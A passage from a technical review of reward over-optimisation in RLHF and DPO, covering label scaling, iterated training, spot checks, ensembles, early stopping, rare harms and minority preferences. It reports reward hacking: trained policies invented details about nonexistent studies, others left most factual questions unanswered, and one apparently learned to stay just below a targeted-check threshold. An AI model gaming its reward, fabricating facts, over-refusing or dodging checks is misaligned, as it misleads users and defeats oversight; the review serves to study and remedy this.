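where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ the KL divergence allowed. Their theory treats every response's reward as an independent normal draw. Since $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, the labels can at best identify the highest of $2M$ draws, which is only about $\sqrt{2 \log 2M}$ standard deviations above average.

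In the experiments, a 70-billion-parameter model supplied between 600 and 300,000 labels for training reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The square root of $\log M$, where $M$ is the number of labels, explained 95–99% of the variation in the peak true reward. $M$ and $\sqrt{M}$ fitted far worse, but plain $\log M$ did almost as well, so the exact form is uncertain. Each prompt had 300 pairs, so 600 labels covered only two prompts, and the curve may reflect the variety of prompts as much as the number of labels.

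If the peak were exactly proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, going from 20,000 to 200,000 labels would raise it by only 11%. A tenfold saving in labels, like the one Asghari and colleagues measured, may therefore correspond to only a moderate difference in quality. The theory also implies that ten times as many labels justify choosing from roughly three to ten times as many responses.

*Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of the gain in a reward model's score did not reflect a gain in true reward. When models of 1 to 2 billion parameters chose the best of 64 responses, this share was 42% for reward models trained on 5,000 preference pairs, 25% for 20,000 and 17% for 80,000.

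They also trained policies by reinforcement learning against two reward models that were both about 80% accurate. By the end of training, 41–66% of the gain was false, but the true reward levelled off instead of falling, which they attribute to the KL penalty. The two reward models led to opposite faults despite their similar accuracy, so accuracy on held-out pairs evidently doesn't show which mistakes training will amplify. Policies trained against one model invented details about nonexistent studies, laws and companies in 97–100% of tests, up from 83–95% before training. Policies trained against the other left 67–98% of factual questions unanswered, up from 10–21%.

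### Direct methods and repeated rounds

DPO also over-optimises, even though it has no separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters on Reddit summaries with DPO and two related losses. As the policies moved away from the reference policy, win rates rose and then fell, and the 2022 formula for over-optimisation in reinforcement learning fitted the curve well. With a weak KL penalty, most of the largest models performed best after a quarter of the data. The smallest began to over-optimise almost immediately.

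The implicit reward's accuracy at ranking pairs barely predicted how good the policy was. One reason may be that probability can shift to responses nobody has judged.

The standard remedy is to collect labels on the new policy's responses, retrain the reward model and repeat. Gao and colleagues predicted that splitting the same total distance $d$ into $k$ rounds would add $\beta d \log k$ to the true reward, assuming that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay constant and the rounds' distances sum to $d$. By this formula, the second round adds as much true reward as the third and fourth together.

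*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) reports four rounds of iterated RLHF with a 410-million-parameter policy. A simulated annotator labelled responses to 1,000 prompts per round. In the first round, the true reward fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. Later rounds avoided this collapse, but the gains diminished after the third round and some over-optimisation remained.

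The best procedure trained the reward model on all the labels collected so far and restarted the policy from its initial weights. Restarting matters because over-optimised policies rarely recovered when training continued from them. A reward model trained only on the latest 1,000 labels also did much better than the first one, so fresh responses helped even without a larger training set. At $1.30 per label, four rounds of 1,000 human labels would cost $5,200, compared with $1,300 for one round.

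### What the remedies cost

A developer can also check some responses during training. Wang and colleagues replaced the score of each checked response with its true reward, and subtracted a penalty if the reward model had greatly overrated it. When they made random checks less often, they raised the penalty to keep its expected value the same. In the targeted version, they checked responses that the main reward model scored much higher than a second reward model did. The win rates are against the starting model.

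| Remedy | Responses checked | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 66.6% |
| Random checks, 2% | about 6,100 | 67.2% |
| Random checks, 5% | about 15,400 | 70.8% |
| Random checks, 20% | about 61,400 | 71.4% |
| Targeted checks | about 25,000 | 73.1% |
| Length penalty | 0 | 60.4% |
| Lower score of two reward models | 0 | 61.4% |

Frequent checks with small penalties worked better than rare checks with large ones. Targeted checks gave about the same improvement per check as random ones. There was also weak evidence that the policy learned to stay just below the threshold that triggers a targeted check.

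The 5% random checks in this experiment took five times as many judgements as training the reward model, which had learned from only 3,000 pairs. At $1.30 each, the checks would cost about $20,000, and people would have to give scores on a consistent scale, which is harder than choosing between two answers. The money could instead be spent on a better reward model. Training on 20,000 pairs instead of 3,000 raised the reward model's accuracy from about 80% to 87%, but the experiment did not compare the checks with training the language model against this better reward model.

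Some methods update the reward model without new labels. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) uses the reward model itself to sort the current policy's responses into good and bad, and *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) adds feedback from the policy. Both keep the reward model better matched to the policy's current responses. But without new labels, the reward model may keep mistakes that the original labels do not contradict.

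Uncertainty penalties need no extra labels either. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) proposed training several reward models and lowering the reward where they disagree. Suppose three models score one answer 1.9, 2 and 2.1, and another 1, 3 and 5. The second answer has the higher mean, 3 against 2. But the first ranks higher if we take the lowest score (1.9 against 1) or subtract half the variance from the mean (2.0 against 1.7).

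*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) derives such rules by replacing the single score with a probability distribution over rewards. If that distribution is normal, guarding against less favourable distributions close to it gives a score of exactly the mean minus a multiple of the variance. This variance penalty complements active selection. An uncertain pair is a good candidate for a label, but until the label arrives, the policy shouldn't be rewarded for the higher score.

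Ensembles work only as far as their members make different mistakes. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* gives the error variance of the average of $J$ reward models as

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{J} + \frac{J-1}{J}\,\rho\right)$$

where $\sigma^2$ is each model's error variance and $\rho$ the correlation between their errors. With $\rho = 0.5$, five models reduce the variance to 60% of a single model's, and a hundred reduce it only to 50.5%. Disagreement reveals nothing about the shared part. Reward models trained on the same few labels are likely to share many errors, because no label corrects what the data leave out. That may be why taking the lower of two scores did worse than no remedy in the experiments of Wang and colleagues, where answers also grew to 728 tokens.

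*Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that more cautious offline training, which kept the policy closer to its reference, made the policy exploit the reward model more in later online training.

Early stopping needs no training labels, but a developer has to find the checkpoint where performance peaks. Distinguishing a 60% win rate from a 57% one at two standard errors takes about 2,200 comparisons for each checkpoint. With human judges, that is about $2,800 per checkpoint, which could exceed the whole training budget. Cheaper signals would help, and *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Shi, Land and colleagues, 2024) reports indicators that reliably accompany declining performance in methods such as DPO. A stronger KL penalty is not clearly a substitute for early stopping. Gao and colleagues found that it acted like early stopping and did not improve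 the true reward at a given KL distance, though they warn that this could depend on their settings.

### Rare harmful responses

A policy can avoid over-optimisation on average and still fail in ways that barely affect its win rate. Suppose it gives a dangerous answer once in 10,000 responses. A test of 1,000 responses would miss this 90% of the time, and 2,000 random training comparisons would contain no example 67% of the time. Yet a service that answers a billion queries a day would give 100,000 dangerous answers every day.

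Better tests can find such failures with fewer samples. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) samples from a deliberately unsafe version of the model and reweights the results, and can estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) uses 1,000 test queries to predict the worst behaviour across 100,000 queries. These methods measure the risk but do not provide the labels needed to reduce it.

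Active selection could help in principle, since Das and colleagues proved that random selection can miss a rare prompt that needs its own features. But a selection rule can pick a harmful response only if the policy or another model has generated it. In *DOG-DPO* (2026), training on 11.6% of the pairs, chosen to cover different directions of preference, recovered most of the safety gains of the full data, which is some evidence that selection need not damage safety. Like most filters for labelled datasets, however, the method reduces the amount of training but not the number of labels needed. The selection studies covered so far report average scores, which barely reflect harms this rare.

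### Minority preferences

Suppose 80% of annotators prefer short answers and 20% prefer long ones. A single Bradley-Terry reward model would give short answers a reward advantage of $\log 4$, or about 1.39. If the reference policy writes both equally often, the optimal policy with a KL coefficient of $\beta = 0.1$ writes short answers $4^{10}$, or about a million, times as often as long ones. Annotators would prefer its short answers to long ones 80% of the time, but the 20% of users who prefer long answers would almost never get one.

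Separate reward models for each group would fix this if there were enough labels. If a group supplies 50 of 500 labels, the standard error on even a single preference is about 7 percentage points. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) found that an earlier method, which trains separate reward models and optimises for the worst-off group, performs poorly when that group is a minority. Learning features shared by all groups raised win rates by up to 20%.

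Selection rules differ in whom they help. In *Who Should We Listen to More?*, Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026) simulated people with different preferences and used each rule to choose which 20% of a model's labels to replace with the simulated people's own. The table shows label quality averaged over four regional datasets, where label quality is 100% minus the average squared error of the label probabilities.

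| Selection rule | Everyone | Worst-served 10% |
|---|---|---|
| No labels replaced | 81.6% | 77.5% |
| Random | 85.3% | 82.0% |
| Certainty rule of Muldrew and colleagues | 82.6% | 78.9% |
| Entropy | 86.5% | 82.2% |
| Disagreement and prompt variety | 86.7% | 83.2% |
| Expected label error (their method) | 90.1% | 87.4% |

Selecting by entropy improved the average by 1.2 points over random selection but hardly helped the worst-served people. The certainty rule did worse than random selection on both measures, probably because the model's confident labels were usually right. The new method uses three stronger models to predict where the labels are wrong, and most of its benefit came from finding these errors. It can also give extra weight to poorly served people, but this added at most 0.3 points for them when no group was given priority.

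After DPO training, the weighted version of the new method closed 75–86% of the gap in average preference prediction between using only model labels and using only the simulated people's own labels. These preferences were synthetic, so the results may not carry over to real minorities.

No method can learn a minority preference if the candidate responses all reflect the majority's taste. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) found that methods could not learn people's differing values from ordinary samples of a model's responses, but could learn them from more varied candidates. The project then collected 233,000 comparisons from 3,603 people in five countries.

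### Loss of general ability

Lost abilities are easier to detect, because benchmarks with known answers need no preference labels. These benchmarks should cover several subjects, because fine-tuning can harm performance on some tasks more than others, as *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) reports for a length-normalised form of DPO.

The evidence on active selection is mixed here too. Training on *DOG-DPO*'s small subset preserved general ability. In Oh and colleagues' harmlessness experiments, with GPT-5-mini as judge, active selection had lower win rates than random selection but left every model with better benchmark accuracy.
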